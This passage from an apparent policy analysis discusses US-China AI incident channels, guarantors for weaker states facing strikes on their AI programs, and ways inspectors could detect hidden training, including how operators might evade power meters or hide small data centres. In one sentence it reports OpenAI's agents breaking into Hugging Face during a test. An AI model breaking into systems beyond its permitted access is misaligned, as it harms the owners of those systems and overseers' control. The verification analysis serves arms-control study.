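The two governments have since begun to build their own channel. After Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, both sides announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House did not say when the channel would open. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted.

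Little of this was clearer two months later. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries exchange methods of testing advanced models before release.

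Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

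Trump's position shifted within days. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", without saying what these would be. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even a modest direct channel between Washington and Beijing could carry information too sensitive to share with a third party. Suppose that AI agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese company's computers during a test that goes wrong, much as OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Beijing might take this for the start of a sabotage campaign. Washington could tell Beijing within hours what had happened, and share technical records that it would never show to Oman or Switzerland. An attacker could also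 use the channel to admit a covert attack privately and say that the attack was over, which it cannot easily do through an outsider that might leak the message.

To notify each other of AI incidents, the US and Chinese governments would first need to hear about them from their own companies. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the governments would have to require companies to report serious incidents, agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

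A direct channel does not solve the information problem, because a government that had ordered the sabotage would also call it an accident. The records would help only if they were hard to fake. The channel also does not penalize lying. It is most useful when neither side wants a larger conflict and the danger is a mistake, and it would be much less useful to a target that suspects a deliberate plan.

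### When the target is a weaker state

A weaker state cannot veto a Security Council resolution or threaten nuclear retaliation, so it needs an outside guarantor more than a stronger state does. It also has more candidates to choose from.

| Candidate | Can it know the striker's aims? | Can it see a breach? | Can it punish one? | Would the target trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | From the limits the striker accepts | Yes, if it sends inspectors | Not if the striker is a permanent member | More if a friendly member votes for the mandate |
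| Chip suppliers and host states | Only those whose help the striker needs | Open attacks only | A little | A host more than a supplier |
| Mediators | Partly, if they know both governments well | No | No | Often |
| Rival great power | Partly, through spying | Yes | Yes, if it cares enough about the target | Yes, but at a price |
| Technical inspectorate | No | It can see whether the program has stopped | No | Only if the striker cannot use its findings to choose targets |

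A rival great power is the only candidate that could punish the United States or China severely. For example, China might protect a state against American strikes in return for bases or influence. But both powers may prefer that no third country build superintelligence, in which case the target would lose its protector when it needed one.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop work on superintelligence everywhere. Article XII would let members attack a project that continued, but only to stop the work, and would rule out regime change. Having two rivals in charge could give a weaker state some reassurance, because neither would want the other to turn a raid into an occupation. The state would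 have much less protection if the rivals had agreed to share the gains.

Chip suppliers have little power to punish the striker, but they can affect what a strike achieves. They could agree beforehand to replace any chips that the striker destroys while inspectors are certifying that the program has stopped, so that an attack would cause no delay. This idea is an inference from the delay calculation. Its weakness is that the US government could block the replacements unless it had accepted the arrangement in advance, because American export rules cover many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

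A host state can offer a more practical guarantee. If the weaker state ran its program in a neighbour's data center, the neighbour could cut the power at the first sign of forbidden work, giving the striker the delay it wanted without an attack. Having to hit the neighbour's territory might also deter an attacker, but Israel struck Doha in 2025 even though Qatar was a mediator and an American partner. Brookings also points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a data center's physical safety. The weaker state would also have to trust the host not to cut the power whenever the striker complained.

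Mediators are most useful to a weaker state before the attack, when Oman or Qatar might persuade it to accept inspections in place of a strike. Mediators cannot independently verify whether an AI program has stopped. An inspectorate could, and both sides would more readily believe a mediator that could cite its findings.

### How inspectors could check an AI program

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centers were doing only what their operators had declared, and that no others were hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Inspectors could use security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things like power use. They could also rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

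Most proposals focus on finding large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes checking that chips are not doing large-scale training. Ideally, inspectors would look only for dangerous development, but Scher and Thiergart consider that impossible for now because nobody understands the dangers well enough.

AI training can be recognized by its power use. In a typical run, thousands of chips each process part of the data, exchange results and begin the next step together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The power used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, depends more on when the requests arrive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect the rhythm of hidden training in a data center whose operator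 has declared only inference. The method still worked against many attempts at concealment, and over a long run it caught most hidden training within a day. It was designed for chips that work in step, so an operator might avoid detection by letting them work more independently, probably with some loss of efficiency.

Inspectors could combine the meter with other evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) separates training from inference using measurements the chips already report, and tests the method on operators who try to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips for later checking, but the design is still only schematic. Baker and colleagues also suggest rerunning parts of a declared job on separate, trusted chips to see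 whether the results match.

These methods are not yet reliable enough for a peace agreement. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the checks based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how well those people lie.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that models can now become more capable by computing for longer when they answer, and that training and inference may come to look alike. A target could also stop training but continue research on algorithms that would make its next run more efficient. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check limits on such research, including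 reviews of training code, but considers some unready and others possibly undesirable.

Hidden data centers are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but about a million may remain unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones look much like other buildings.

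The last column below, calculated separately, shows how long each site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run that the MIRI draft treaty would allow. The calculation assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity.

| Number of H100 chips | Power use | What an outsider might see | Time to reach the treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|
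| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's | About 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | About 3 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | About 7 hours |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the treaty limit in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a government worked hard to hide them. Inspectors could more confidently rule out the largest projects, which need far more chips for months. A striker would have reason to value their findings if it worried about projects on that scale, but would remain suspicious if it worried about any training at all.

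### How a certificate can prevent a strike or help to plan one

A striker that wants only delay has less reason to attack a program that has already stopped. Suppose the striker thinks there is a 50% chance that the target has secretly resumed training. Suppose also that inspectors certify the program as stopped 95% of the time if it has stopped, and 20% of the time if it has resumed. With these invented numbers, Bayes' rule implies that a certificate should raise the striker's confidence that the program has stopped from 50% to about 83%.

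In the earlier delay example, a second attack was worth 10 to the striker while the program was down and 40 once it had recovered. Without inspectors, the striker would value an attack at 25, halfway between the two. A certificate from inspectors who miss a fifth of violations lowers that to about 15. If they missed half, it would be about 20.

Inspectors can also give the striker a reason to attack. When they refuse a certificate, the striker's belief that the program has stopped falls to 0.06, and the value of an attack rises to about 38. On these numbers, they would wrongly refuse an honest target 5% of the time. With monthly reports and independent errors, it would have a 71% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in two years. An agreement would therefore need to require a second inspection, perhaps by a different team, before anyone could treat a refusal as permission to strike.

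The more serious danger is that inspectors tell the striker where to aim, as Saddam Hussein feared in the 1990s. Satellites have usually found the large data centers already, but an inspection could reveal where the smaller sites are, which transformer or cooling pump would disable a data center, and where the staff live. If some chips were on a military base, inspectors might also learn about its defences.

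The MIRI draft would have states move their chips into monitored facilities. This arrangement makes inspection easiest, but it could also make an attack easiest, because a bomber could disable all the chips at once, just as an operator could by cutting the power. A nuclear power might accept this risk because openly attacking it would be so dangerous, but a weaker state would be putting its whole program in a few known buildings with less to deter an attack.

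Inspectors could reduce the risk by telling the striker as little as possible. Sealed meters could report only whether they had detected training, and a neutral body could keep the readings. The inspection teams could exclude citizens of the striking state. These measures would help little in the search for hidden sites. There, inspectors would want tips from intelligence agencies, as UNSCOM did in Iraq, and those agencies would probably include the striker's own. MIRI adds that inspections obtained by threatening an attack would need especially close scrutiny before anyone trusted them.

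### A combined package for a weaker target

No single candidate could do everything the target needs, but several could each cover a different weakness. The following package is an inference from the earlier cases.

The Security Council would authorize force against a list of named data centers for 60 days, and would rule out attacks on power grids, military networks and political leaders. A further campaign would need a new vote. A partner whose bases or airspace the attacker needed would have to approve each strike publicly. For two years after the first strike, inspectors would check that the program had stopped, and no party could attack as long as the inspectors certified that it had. Before the strike, the attacker would deposit money with a third country, which would pay it to the target if the attacker broke the limits.

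In the earlier belief test, the target loses 10 from one limited strike, 100 from an unlimited campaign and 40 from fighting back. It initially believes there is a 50% chance that the striker's aims are limited. Suppose that 60% of strikers with limited aims would accept the package, compared with 20% of those with wider aims. When the target sees the striker accept, it raises its estimate to 75%. It then expects to lose 32.5 by holding back, which is less than the 40 it would lose by fighting back, so it holds back.

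The striker's consent to the four parts counts as one piece of evidence. A striker that planned to evade the mandate would probably plan to evade the other conditions too, so a target that treated each consent as separate proof would overestimate how much it had learned.

The target prefers holding back to fighting by only a small margin. If it expects a second authorized strike, its expected loss from holding back rises to exactly 40, the same as its loss from fighting, and if it expects a third, it would rather fight. The inspections therefore have to replace later strikes rather than just accompany them. If leaked findings would raise the loss from an unlimited campaign to 120, the target would still hold back after one strike, but the probability it assigns to limited aims would have to be at least 0.73 instead of 0.67. If the striker had deceived the target before and the target started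 with a probability of 0.3, it would reach only 0.56 and fight back.

For the breach test, suppose the striker values the deposit at 20 and sees a 50% chance of losing it, so the expected penalty is 10. Attacking without the partner's help would reduce the attack's value by another 10. The table shows the striker's choice after a clean certificate, except where there are no inspectors.

| Arrangement | Value of another attack | Reduction without the partner | Expected penalty | Striker's choice |
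|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full package | 15 | 10 | 10 | Stops |
| No inspectors | 25 | 10 | 10 | Attacks |
| Striker does not need the partner | 15 | 0 | 10 | Attacks |
| No deposit | 15 | 10 | 0 | Attacks |
| Vague mandate, so only a 20% chance of losing the deposit | 15 | 10 | 4 | Attacks |
| Full package, but the striker wants to overthrow the government | 60 | 10 | 10 | Attacks |

Each part is necessary only because the penalty is small. A deposit of 40 would stop a striker that wanted only delay even if either the inspectors or the partner were missing, but not if both were. Stopping the striker that wanted to overthrow the government would require a deposit of more than 100.

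### The case that the package would work

A striker that really wants delay could get more from the package than from bombing. Bombing might delay the program by only ten months or so, as in the earlier example, and the target would then try to hide whatever it rebuilt. Inspectors could keep the program stopped for two years and let the striker see much of what was happening. The striker would have to give up the freedom to attack again, but it would have less need to attack.

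The target would also benefit, because it would know which buildings were at risk, when the authority to attack them ended and what it had to do to avoid another strike. Under an ordinary promise of limited aims, it would have to guess all this from the striker's speeches and aircraft movements.

The partner might keep its word out of self-interest. If a neighbour expected retaliation against its own cities, it would have good reason to refuse to support a second strike after inspectors issued a clean certificate. Saudi Arabia similarly refused to support the American operation in the Strait of Hormuz in May 2026. The neighbour would not have to judge the striker's motives, because the inspectors could tell it whether there was still a reason to attack.

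### The case that it would fail

The strongest objection is that the two tests depend on each other. The belief test assumed that only 20% of strikers with wider aims would accept the package. Under the breach test, however, such a striker could break the agreement, lose 20 and still gain 40. If accepting the terms persuaded the target to hold back, the striker would have good reason to accept. Once more than 30% of these strikers accept, the target's belief falls below two thirds and it fights back.

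Assembling the package would also take time. In 1990 the Security Council took almost four months to move from first demanding that Iraq leave Kuwait to adopting Resolution 678, even though everyone could see the occupation. A government that thought a rival was weeks away from superintelligence would be unlikely to wait while diplomats chose inspectors and drafted a list of buildings. It might instead turn to covert sabotage, which needs neither a mandate nor a partner. The United States and China would also both have to let the resolution pass, but Trump told the Shenzhen summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

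Governments could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on the inspectors, the deposit and the wording of a mandate before any crisis. The first objection is harder to answer, because an attacker with wider aims would still lose little by accepting the package. It would be more reluctant to accept a condition that made its real plan difficult to carry out.

One such condition is that the striker move most of its forces away before the strike. A few bombers or missiles can destroy a data center, so a striker that wanted only delay would lose little by sending its other aircraft, ships and troops home, while one that hoped to bring down the government would lose much of its ability to do so. If the withdrawal reduced the value of that larger war from 60 to 15, the partner's refusal and the deposit would be enough to stop it. The target could use satellites to watch the ships leave, without relying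 on a third party's word.
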